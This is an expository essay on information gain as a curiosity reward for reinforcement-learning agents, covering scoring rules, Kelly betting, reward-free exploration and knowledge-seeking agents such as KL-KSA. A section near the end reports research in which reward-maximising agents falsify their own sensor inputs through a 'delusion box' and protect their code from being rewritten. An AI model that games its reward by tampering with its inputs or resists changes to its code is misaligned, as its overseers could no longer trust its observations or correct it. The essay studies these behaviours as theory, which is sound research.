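The formula comes from rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing a message when some errors are acceptable. The higher β is, the closer the target must be to the best action. If the agent in the running example accepts an average loss of 0.05 per pull relative to always choosing the better arm, the information it needs falls from 1 bit to about 0.28 bits. If it accepts a loss of 0.1, it needs none, because it can always take the safe arm.

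Allowing the agent to choose any near-best action doesn't reduce the information required as much. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier target that picks at random among all actions within some margin of the best. With a margin of 0.2, this target still requires 0.31 bits, because the agent must avoid the unknown arm when it is the 0.2 arm but sometimes choose it when it is the 0.8 arm. Always taking the safe arm stays within the same margin and requires no information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) cites the possibility of such simpler targets as a reason to calculate the target.

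Arumugam and Van Roy then choose actions using the information-directed sampling ratio, but they measure information about the calculated target instead of the best action. Their earlier paper, *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), found that easier targets could help an agent find the best policy faster than Thompson sampling did. But the designer still has to choose β, which sets the trade-off between information and reward, much as the information weight does.

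Other methods define relevance by reward. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) rewards errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, so a noisy television distracts the agent only if it affects that reward. Neither coin affects it, because both displays always give a reward of 0.5. But the agent can still be drawn to irreducible noise in the rewards themselves. An arm known to give a reward 80% of the time still produces a prediction error on every pull. A bonus therefore needs separate tests for whether uncertainty is relevant and whether it is reducible.

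Caron and colleagues count information about both rewards and the effects of actions. An agent that counted only information about rewards would ignore the coins, but it could also fail to learn how to reach a reward whose location it already knew. The effects of actions matter whenever they determine which rewards the agent can get.

### When the agent can't tell what will matter

The case for rewarding all learning is that an agent often can't know in advance which parameters will be useful. Arumugam and Van Roy acknowledge that a designer without full knowledge of the environment may choose a poor target. Letting the agent calculate the target only partly solves this, because the calculation relies on the agent's model and on a reward function the designer has already chosen.

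Suppose the unknown coin is secretly linked to the unknown arm, so that it favours heads exactly when the arm is the 0.8 arm. One look at the coin then gives as much information about the arm as one pull. An agent that assumes the two are independent and seeks only information about the best arm has no reason to look. An agent rewarded for learning any parameter does look, so it at least collects data that might reveal the link.

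The targeted agent fails here because its model rules out the link, not because it targets relevant information. If the model gave the link a 10% chance, a look would offer about 0.002 nats of information about the arm, roughly a hundredth of what a pull offers. That figure would be correct if the 10% were well founded. An agent with a good model can be uncertain about what is relevant and still calculate how much each observation is likely to help. The argument for broad curiosity is strongest when the agent's model leaves out real connections.

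The case for rewarding an agent for learning its whole model is also strong when the task may change. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) describes agents that collect varied behaviours. If those behaviours also vary in a feature that is a distraction in the present task, they can be useful in a later task where that feature is essential. Kandemir and Çelikok's bonus for learning the whole model supports the same conclusion, since its guarantee held even when an adversary set the goals.

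For a fixed task with a known reward and a reasonably complete model, it is better to reward information about the decision than broad curiosity. Broad curiosity guards against a mistaken model, but the more there is to learn, the more reward the agent gives up. It gives up about 0.3 units of reward with one unknown coin and 29 with a hundred. With an endless supply of new coins, it never returns to the safe arm.

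An agent can change its target as it learns. Arumugam and Van Roy's agents recalculate theirs, so a parameter that seemed unimportant at first can become part of the target later. But this works only if the model already allows for the possibility that the parameter matters, and if the agent observes something relevant to it while pursuing its earlier targets.

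## When information gain is itself the right goal

So far, information gain has been valuable only as a means to something else, usually reward. In a few problems, though, an observation's information gain equals the increase in expected reward it brings.

### Payment for accurate probabilities

Suppose that after its last pull the agent must report a probability for each kind of arm, and its payment depends on the report and the arm's true kind. A formula for such payments is called a *scoring rule*. The logarithmic rule pays *A* × ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the agent gave to the true kind and *A* is a positive constant. The payment is never positive, so in effect the agent pays a fine that shrinks as *q* approaches 1.

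An agent with belief *p* does best under this rule by reporting *p*. Rules that make honesty the uniquely best policy are *strictly proper*. The honest agent expects a payment of −*A* × H(θ), where H is entropy, or −*A* × H(θ | *y*) on average if it sees *y* first. The observation is therefore worth:

*A* × [H(θ) − H(θ | *y*)] = *A* × information gain

With *A* = 1 and an even split between the two kinds of arm, the agent expects ln 0.5 = −0.693. After one pull it expects 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500. The difference is 0.193 nats.

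The constant *A* is an information weight that nobody has to guess. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* makes this point about a logarithmic rule with the same kind of multiplier. An agent that will receive one unit of reward per nat for its report should pull the unknown arm even on the last pull. That pull gives up 0.1 in reward but gains 0.193 in payment, and it would be a mistake without the payment.

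Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, began by observing that scientists rarely have a clear idea of the utility of their results. He treated the scientist as choosing a distribution *q*(θ) to report, and asked what form the utility of that choice could take. If the utility is strictly proper, smooth and *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability the report gives to the true θ, it must be *A* ln *q*(θ) + *B*(θ). The term *B* doesn't depend on the report, and it cancels when we compare looking with not looking.

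A short calculation shows why the logarithm appears. Let *f*(*q*) be the payment for giving the truth a probability of *q*. If the agent believes each possibility has probability *p*, it chooses its reports *q* to maximise the sum of *p* *f*(*q*), with the reports adding up to 1. At the best report, *p* *f*′(*q*) has the same value for every possibility. Honesty requires *q* = *p*, so *x* *f*′(*x*) must be the same for all the probabilities in any belief. With three or more possibilities, this forces *x* *f*′(*x*) to be constant, and the logarithm is the function with that property. With only two, *x* *f*′(*x*) only has to equal its value at 1 − *x*, and many other functions meet that condition. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that locality singles out the logarithmic rule only when there are more than two possibilities, so locality can't single it out in the two-armed problem.

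In a blog post also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sahel13 concedes that locality is also the hardest condition to defend. Suppose the unknown arm could pay 80%, 70% or 20% of the time, and the truth is 80%. An agent that leans towards 70% is nearly right, but a local rule gives it no credit for being close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Graham Oddie. The flag of Suriname has one star. Somebody certain that it has two is closer to the truth than somebody undecided between two and three, yet most measures of accuracy don't score the first person higher.

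### Other payoffs

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that almost any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule, which scores a reported belief by the loss from taking the best action under that belief. Each rule has its own entropy, the lowest loss the agent can expect given its belief, and the value of an observation is the expected reduction in that entropy. This reduction is the value of information when the rule comes from the decision the agent faces, and information gain when the rule is logarithmic.

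Different scoring rules can rank the same two observations differently. The table compares one observed pull with the earlier inspection that finds a fault in half of the 0.2 arms and none of the 0.8 arms. The Brier rule penalizes the agent by the square of the difference between its probability and the truth. The rule that rewards a correct guess comes from *Changes in Utility as Information*, which presents it alongside the logarithmic rule.

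| Payoff | Worth of one observed pull | Worth of the inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic rule, *A* = 1 | 0.193 | 0.216 |
| Brier rule | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 1 for naming the right kind of arm | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| One pull, with a safe arm worth 0.6 | 0.040 | 0 |

Only the logarithmic rule favours the inspection, because it heavily rewards the agent for completely ruling out a possibility. Of the two actions, only the inspection can do this, and it does so only some of the time.

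*A feature of logarithmic scoring rule* (Pruss, 2024) gives a reason to favor the logarithmic rule that doesn't rely on locality. Suppose a researcher is certain that the unknown arm is the 0.8 arm, and a colleague is only 90% sure. Under the Brier rule, the researcher should expect one observed pull to raise the colleague's penalty from 0.010 to 0.020, because the expected harm from a misleading failure outweighs the expected benefit from a success. The researcher would then have a paternalistic reason to keep the evidence from the colleague. Under the logarithmic rule, the same pull improves the colleague's expected score from −0.105 to −0.095, and no such reason ever arises if people agree on how likely each result is under each hypothesis. This matters more for a research community than for a single agent choosing its own observations.

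### A gambler with inside information

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the same equality without a scoring rule. His gambler has a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while the bookmakers are still taking bets. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything each time maximises his expected capital but eventually leaves him broke. He instead maximises the expected logarithm of his capital. In an endless series of bets, he almost surely gets ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction of their capital, and stays ahead.

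Imagine a long series of new unknown arms, with a bookmaker who offers even money on the kind of each one. The gambler watches one pull of each arm before betting. The pull points to the right kind 80% of the time, and the best stake is 60% of his capital. A win multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4, so the growth rate is:

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.278 bits per bet

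That is about 21% per bet. Without the pull, even-money bets offer no growth at all, so the pull adds exactly its information gain.

The equality holds even at unfair odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. Suppose the odds imply that 75% of the arms are 0.8 arms, when only half are. The gambler's capital would then grow by 0.208 bits per bet without watching a pull and by 0.486 after watching one, still a difference of 0.278. The equality fails if the bookmaker takes a cut. If a winning dollar returns $1.80 instead of $2, the pull adds only 0.19 bits. If it returns $1.20, the pull adds nothing, because even the better bet loses money on average.

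Information gain is the right goal only if the gambler can also reinvest his winnings. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should maximise his expected winnings, so at even money he should prefer the observed pull, which is worth 60 cents to him, to the inspection, which is worth 50 cents. A gambler who can reinvest should prefer the inspection, which adds 0.311 bits. Kelly objected to using information as a general yardstick. Engineers had been designing radar detectors to transmit as much information as possible, and he wrote that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified".

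Similar mathematics applies to populations, because organisms reinvest by reproducing. A desert plant hedges against wet and dry years when some of its seeds germinate and others stay dormant. If the seeds can respond to a cue about the coming rain, the population's long-run growth rate can rise by at most the information the cue carries about the rain. The increase reaches that limit if, for example, germinating seeds survive only in wet years and dormant seeds only in dry years. If both types do fairly well in both kinds of year, the cue can increase growth by much less.

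### Tasks not yet known

An agent may have to explore before anyone tells it what to do. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in an environment with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps. The agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, which may be chosen adversarially, and must plan from the data it has already collected.

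Ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² to find, with high probability, a policy within about ε of the best for every possible reward function. Any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² episodes. When the reward is known from the start, on the order of *H*²*SA*/ε² is enough, so preparing for every task adds a factor of *S*. The extra episodes are needed because the agent has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each state, whereas an agent with a known task needs to learn only how good each action's results are on average.

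For each state and step, the algorithm creates a reward for being in that state at that step. It uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there, then collects data by following a random mixture of these policies. It can ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it then with probability below ε/(2*SH*²). There are at most *SH* combinations of state and step, and reaching one can bring at most *H* units of reward, so the ignored combinations contribute at most ε/2 to any policy's expected reward. For the rest, the algorithm guarantees *coverage*, which means that no policy would take any action in any of these states more than 2*SAH* times as often as the exploring agent does.

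Coverage depends on where the agent has been, while information gain depends on what it believes. An agent that is 99% sure a door is locked expects at most 0.056 nats from trying it, so it may not try the door before exploration ends. If the door is actually unlocked, the agent will have no data for a task on the other side. Information gain is also a total over everything the agent learns. Suppose an agent has learned the bias of a hundred coins but hasn't tried one door that is equally likely to be open or locked. It has 99% of the available information but may still fail a task that depends on the door. The simple environment that Viteri and colleagues constructed supports the same concern.

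However, an information bonus has roughly the right shape for reward-free exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the exploration requirement of Kaufmann and colleagues' algorithm grew with *H*². Ménard and colleagues then reduced this to *H* with a bonus that shrinks as 1/*n* after *n* visits, instead of the usual 1/√*n*. Parameter information gain also shrinks as 1/*n*. That can be too fast when a known reward competes with the bonus, but reward-free exploration has no such reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to worlds with too many states to count, where the exploring agent's only reward is again based on its own uncertainty.

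A designer who can narrow the tasks down to *N* candidates can save a lot of exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* cites an algorithm for this case whose exploration requirement grows with *S* × log *N* instead of *S*². With 1,000 states and 20 candidates, this replaces a factor of 1,000 with a factor of about 3, though the two bounds also depend differently on *H*.

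Nats aren't necessarily the right unit when the task is unknown, either. Suppose the agent will later choose once between the unknown arm and a safe arm whose reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. One observed pull now would raise the agent's expected reward by 0.0162, and the inspection would raise it by 0.0150, so the pull is better even though it yields fewer nats. These gains are the Brier values in the table multiplied by 0.18. The logarithmic rule would be right if the later choices more often depended on whether the agent was nearly certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Ben Levinstein, building on results by Mark Schervish, that derives a family of scoring rules from the practical decisions a belief might guide.

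### Accuracy as a final value

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to gather evidence only if the result might change what it does. Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, argues that an experiment can be worth doing even when nothing practical depends on it, because states of belief can have value in themselves. If that value meets a condition he calls cogency, an experiment is justified whenever its outcome could change what the experimenter believes.

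Wayne Myrvold and Alejandro Pérez Carballo developed the idea using strictly proper measures of the value of a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The argument is Good's, with beliefs in place of actions. An agent that looks could keep its old belief whatever it saw. But if the result changes its mind, the new belief has a higher expected value than the old one, calculated using the new belief. Free evidence that might change the agent's mind therefore always has positive expected value. This agent has a reason to look at the unknown coin, even though looking is worthless to an agent that wants only reward.

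*Veritism*, the most common account of what makes a belief valuable, holds that accuracy is the sole fundamental source of epistemic value. A belief is more accurate the more confidence it places in truths and the less in falsehoods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* lists wisdom, understanding and a love of truth among the rival or additional candidates, and these are not measured in nats. Even a veritist has no special reason to measure accuracy in nats, since the Brier rule is strictly proper, like the logarithmic rule, and is popular among philosophers. Veritism supports rewarding an agent for accuracy, but rewarding it for information gain in particular needs a further argument, such as Bernardo's.

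Campbell-Moore and Salow's cautious agents are an exception here, as they were to Good's theorem. Getting evidence also usually means giving something up, so an agent that values both accuracy and reward still needs an information weight. The weight then reflects how much the agent, or its designer, cares about knowing, and no calculation about future reward can show that it is wrong.

### Trivial truths

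If accuracy is all that matters, trivial truths seem to count as much as important ones. Treanor, in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, illustrates this objection with two doors. Behind one is the exact distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse. The objection is that an inquirer would surely care which door they opened, so inquiry must aim at more than truth. Levin, in *Intellectually virtuous inquirer and the practical value of truth*, distinguishes this from a second problem, which is that a veritist seems bound to prefer a dull inquiry that is sure to produce many trivial truths to a serious one that might produce nothing.

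One reply is that the objection assumes the two truths are equal in amount, when perhaps someone who learns how stars form has learned more. But information gain measures amount, and it can be greater for the truth about the sand. If the distance could have any of 1,000 equally likely values, learning it yields 6.9 nats, while learning whether stars form in a certain way yields at most 0.693 nats. So the objection is more serious for an information bonus than for veritism in general.

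Pritchard instead argues, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, that truth can be a fundamental value without all truths being equally valuable. He asks how an intellectually virtuous inquirer would pursue truth, and thinks such a person would prefer weighty truths. *Duncan Pritchard on the Epistemic Value of Truth* (2022) examines whether this appeal to virtue succeeds. Even if it does, it gives a designer little help, because the designer would still have to tell the agent which truths are weighty.

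The most practical reply is to weight the scores. An agent could get full credit for accuracy about the unknown arm and a hundredth as much for accuracy about each coin. The total stays strictly proper, so free evidence still never lowers the expected score. The remaining difficulty is choosing the weights. If they reflect only usefulness for a task, the agent is again valuing information for the sake of reward.

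Levinstein objects that the importance of a truth can depend on how the world turns out. Facts about a stranger's welfare matter far more to you if you will one day fall in love with that person. If the weights vary in this way, the score may no longer be proper. Suppose accuracy about the unknown arm counts four times as much if it is the 0.8 arm as if it is the 0.2 arm. Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that thinks the two kinds equally likely would maximize its expected score by reporting an 80% chance of the 0.8 arm. A designer should therefore fix each question's weight in advance, regardless of the answer.

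### Being accurate and becoming accurate

Valuing an accurate belief is different from valuing the process of learning. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, information gain is the expected accuracy of the belief after an observation minus its accuracy before. From a fixed starting point, an agent that maximises its total gain also maximises its final accuracy, if every change in its uncertainty counts towards the total. The two goals differ when the agent can influence its starting point or when some changes don't count.

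For example, suppose one agent knows from the start that the unknown arm is the 0.8 arm, while another starts with an even split and finds out. Both end up equally accurate, but a reward for learning gives the second agent 0.693 nats and the first nothing, so it favours starting ignorant. The same kind of reward led the agent in the earlier example to refuse the clairvoyant's free answer. If that agent instead earned its two units per nat for the accuracy of its final belief, its best expected total would be 0.5 − 2 × 0.500 = −0.50 without the answer and 0.70 with it, so it would accept.

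An agent that is rewarded for each information gain can also create its own ignorance. It could repeatedly shake a coin under a cup, look at it, and collect 0.693 nats, even though its belief about the coin would be no more accurate after each round than before. A designer who wants a knowledgeable agent can avoid this problem by rewarding accuracy directly, or by rewarding gains from every source and penalizing every loss. The state information term in expected free energy includes no such penalty. If the agent doesn't care which way the coin lands and shaking carries no penalty, it does better on that objective by shaking the cup and looking again than by leaving the coin alone.

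## What agents do when they maximise information gain alone

An agent can collect endless reward from the coin under the cup because every shake creates something new to learn. A fixed unknown, such as the unknown arm's probability of paying, offers only a limited amount of information, provided the agent updates its belief exactly.

### A limit on the total

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove that information gains are additive in expectation. Suppose an agent's belief moves from *p*₀ to *p*₁ after one observation and to *p*₂ after another. The logarithm in the divergence of *p*₂ from *p*₀ splits in two:

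ln(*p*₂/*p*₀) = ln(*p*₂/*p*₁) + ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)

The first part, averaged over *p*₂, is the gain from the second observation. The beliefs the agent might hold after the second observation average out to *p*₁, so the second part becomes the gain from the first observation. Over a lifetime, the expected gains therefore add up to the mutual information between the unknown and everything the agent observes, which can't exceed the initial entropy, one bit in the running example. The expected gain is 0.278 bits from the first pull of the unknown arm and 0.182 from the second, and the total approaches one bit as the agent keeps pulling.

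The gains an agent actually receives needn't add up in this way. If one pull pays and the next doesn't, the agent's belief moves by 0.278 bits and then by 0.322 bits in the other direction, a total of 0.600 bits, although the agent is back at an even split. If the two pulls agree, the moves add up to only 0.395 bits, but the final belief is 0.677 bits from the original. The agent expects the pulls to differ 32% of the time, so the average gain is 0.46 bits whether it adds up the moves or compares its final belief with its original one. It can't use reversals to increase its expected gain because it can't make them happen.

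An exact reasoner therefore earns nothing by forgetting and relearning. Its belief reflects everything it has observed, so learning the same fact again offers no gain. An agent that can lose what it knew can earn reward this way. Suppose an agent has seen two payouts, is 94% sure that it has the 0.8 arm, and can reset its memory to an even split. After each reset it can earn the same gains again. If its reward counts every change of belief, the reset itself earns 1.09 bits, which is more than there was to learn about the arm. Neural networks can also forget and relearn without a reset, because training on new data may overwrite what they learned from old data.

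Some learners can keep receiving reward even when they forget nothing. Viteri and colleagues analyse a learner that is rewarded whenever an update lets it describe its records more briefly. In their example, every observation after the first is identical to it. With one choice of description language, the learner still receives at least one unit of reward for every repetition, because each reward is based on a longer record than the last.

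The limit also depends on how the designer measures a change of belief. Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Telling the agent the unknown arm's kind changes two probabilities by 0.5 each, for a reward of 1. Three pulls of the arm leave the agent unsure of its kind but have an expected reward of 1.27, because the agent also earns reward when a pull moves its belief back towards an earlier value.

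The limit on total information gain is finite only if the initial entropy is finite. If a coin's bias could be any number from 0 to 1, the total gain grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of the number of tosses. Sun and colleagues also describe an endless series of increasingly complicated bandits, which become available so quickly that the total gain is infinite even if the agent discounts later gains.

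### Agents built to seek knowledge

Theorists have designed several agents whose only goal is to gain knowledge. Most are variants of AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable environment possible, treats simpler ones as more probable, and takes the actions that maximise expected reward under those beliefs. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the whole environment, so the agent needs no teacher to reward it.

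That agent seeks observations that are improbable under its own model. This works in a deterministic environment, where an improbable observation rules out many of the environments the agent had thought possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking improbable observations and seeking information are the same goal there. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts the agent in a random environment, much as the noisy television does.

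*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solved this with KL-KSA, an agent that maximises its expected information gain about which environment it is in. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that KL-KSA is rewarded for reducing the uncertainty in its model, so it gets no reward for observing noise in the environment.

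The main theorem is that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Many agents never do. For example, an agent that always takes the safe arm predicts its own future perfectly but learns nothing about the unknown arm. KL-KSA would never take the safe arm or watch the fair coin, because it would learn nothing from either. It would divide its time between the unknown arm and the unknown coin until it was nearly certain about both. By then it would know what every option does and would have earned an average of 0.5 per step.

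The additivity bound helps explain the theorem. If the agent always follows the most informative plan and has only a finite amount to learn, the information available from every plan eventually shrinks towards zero. The environments that the agent still considers likely must then imply the same predictions about what each plan would lead to. The theorem requires conditions on the prior and on how far ahead the agent plans. It also covers only plans that start from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't apply to opportunities the agent has already missed.

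### Falsified inputs

An agent that controls its own sensors may be able to raise its score without achieving anything in the world. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another.

An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show the highest possible reward. If it could otherwise earn 0.6 per step, Ring and Orseau's argument implies that it will switch to the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box works. An agent with a goal defined by its observations programs the box to show that the goal is complete. An agent that wants to predict correctly feeds itself a predictable sequence. But a knowledge-seeking agent that wrote the program already knows what the box will show, so it learns nothing. The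 box also hides the outside world, from which the agent could have learned something. They conclude that such an agent will not use the box consistently.

This argument is presented without a full proof and concerns an agent that already knows how its environment works. It also assumes that the agent connects the program it wrote with the observations it receives. In many practical systems, one network chooses the actions and another learns from the observations. The first could set the box to produce a sequence that looks random but follows a hidden rule, and the system would earn reward while the second slowly learned the rule. The argument also does not cover an agent that can erase its own memory, because the box changes only what the agent sees.

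In a second version of the problem, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. The reward-maximising agent can already get full reward from the box, so it only needs to keep its code intact, and it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a cruder program would learn less, but it gains nothing from survival alone. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument is some reason to trust what such an agent believes, but not to expect that people would like how it gathers information.

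### Whether the agent collects the best evidence

In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues asked whether agents that maximise various curiosity rewards end up with the best evidence available. In their main example, a machine's alarm will either sound once, at a moment the agent can't predict, or stay silent forever. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. *Play* keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a known rule, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

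Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the records collected under one could be turned into convincing imitations of the records the other would have collected. The method may use random numbers, but it must work in every possible world without depending on which one is real. This extends Blackwell's idea of a garbling from single experiments to whole policies. The error of an imitation is the largest difference, over all events and possible worlds, between the probabilities that the imitation and the original give to the same event.

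An agent that inspects can imitate one that plays, by copying the alarm's record and making up display outputs from the known rule. The reverse is impossible. However long a playing agent has listened in silence, the alarm may still ring later or may never ring. Its records are the same in both cases, so any method of reconstructing the startup answer must give the same answers in both, although the correct answers are opposite. The error is at least 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The table shows what the optimal agents do under each objective:

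| Objective | Choice at startup |
| --- | --- |
| Bonus for rarely seen observations | Play, if it plans for 64 steps or more |
| Surprise | Play, for every discount rate |
| Empowerment (how much its actions affect what it sees) | Play, for every discount rate |
| Information gain, with a deadline or discounting | Inspection |
| Information gain, endless and undiscounted | Indifferent |

Information gain is the only objective in the table that ever favours inspection, and in the one case where it doesn't, inspecting and listening tie. With the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, the agent has two bits to learn about the alarm. Inspection provides one of them at once, but an agent that listens forever expects to gain both anyway. If the agent doesn't care when it learns, the additivity bound makes the two choices equal.

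Whether this tie is a real failure depends on whether the agent must do well in every possible world or only on average. After ten silent alarm checks, an agent that chose to play assigns only about a 0.1% chance to the alarm ever ringing, so by its own beliefs it has lost very little except time. The error of 0.5 arises because, at any moment, the alarm will still ring in some improbable world.

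Three more objectives do badly, each in its own small environment where one action reveals an unknown bit. An agent rewarded for varied actions and unpredictable results takes that action a third of the time. An agent that tries to spread its time evenly over situations never takes it, and one rewarded for developing distinguishable skills takes it at most half the time.

Another example tests rewards for changes of belief. There are four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One option reveals all four at once, while the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the rewards are:

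| Reward for a change of belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. Both it and the absolute change come from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues that introduced KL-KSA, and both favour learning less. Each halving of the possibilities earns one unit of absolute change, but revealing the full answer at once earns at most two. Both rewards still lead the agent to inspect the alarm machine, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that a reward will pass others like it.

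Viteri and colleagues also prove that a policy with strictly better evidence than another earns strictly higher total information gain, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds, the prior gives each of them some probability, and the agent doesn't discount. The same is true of the Brier reward, and of any other reward that adds up to the rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's belief. The number of worlds matters because an error that is small on average must also be small in each world, as long as no world is too improbable. The theorem applies to the two-armed problem, which has only two possible worlds.

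The theorem does not rank policies under which the agent learns different things. If an agent can read one of two hidden bits but not both, neither choice is better by this criterion. The criterion also does not depend on whether the evidence is useful, so learning about the unknown coin counts as much as learning about the unknown arm.

Viteri and colleagues then designed objectives that directly minimise the error in imitating other policies, and compared them with existing ones on 22 sets of four or eight small worlds. For each set, they took six reference policies that act for three steps. They then counted the sets in which an objective's chosen policy collected enough evidence to imitate all six references with an error of at most 0.02:

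| Objective | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Bonus for rarely seen observations | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The new objectives did best with five steps, but not with four. In another test, three-step policies had to imitate the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimising the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 sets and lost in two. But a control that minimised the maximum error while keeping the Brier reward at least as high beat minimising the average error in 15 sets and lost in six. Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark of theirs produced no wins over the Brier reward. They don't claim that the new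 objectives are better in general. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy.

### Irreversible harm

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because there is nothing left to learn inside one. This protection depends on the agent already believing that something is a trap. If a door has an even chance of opening onto an inescapable pit, and the agent would see which it was, opening the door yields one bit of information, so the agent has a reason to open it. It also has a reason to explore everything else first, since falling in would end its learning, but once it has little else to learn, it has little to lose. The agent treats a trap as bad only because the trap stops it from learning, and its objective does not include harm to anyone else.

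*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, an agent that seeks reward as well as knowledge. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its present position, whichever computable environment it is in. In the strong version this holds at every late step, and in the weak version it holds only on average over time. Inq was the first agent with the strong property. It explores more when it expects to gain more information, and it needs a bounded planning horizon.

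Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act.

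The proof supposes that an agent has given up on some course of action, such as jumping off a cliff. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can never give up for good, and it tries everything infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt carries a one in 1,000 risk of destruction, the agent's chance of survival is 37% over 1,000 attempts, about 0.005% over 10,000, and zero over infinitely many.

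The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The known asymptotically optimal agents come to harm even without this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. This assumption is the most open to dispute, because a designer could build in the knowledge that jumping off cliffs never leads to high reward. The result holds only in the limit of infinite time, so we can't use it to predict how soon the harm will come.

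Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues need an assumption of this kind in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* to show that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time in general environments. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in environments where some mistakes are irreversible.

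The theorem may not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount of 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never work. Another try would then have an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. It may be wrong, but Cohen and colleagues regard giving up as reasonable when exploration is dangerous. An information bonus large enough to keep the agent exploring would also bring back the danger.

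Existing ways to make exploration safer include penalising risk or variable rewards, having the agent learn from demonstrations, letting it practise in a simulator, and restricting it to actions from which it can probably return. Parents similarly spend years trying to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, on the principle that "breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Mentee normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it defers to the mentor's choice. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching, about both the environment and the mentor's habits. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The proof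 uses the additivity bound, since an agent that kept deferring with more than some fixed probability would gain infinite information, but Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn.

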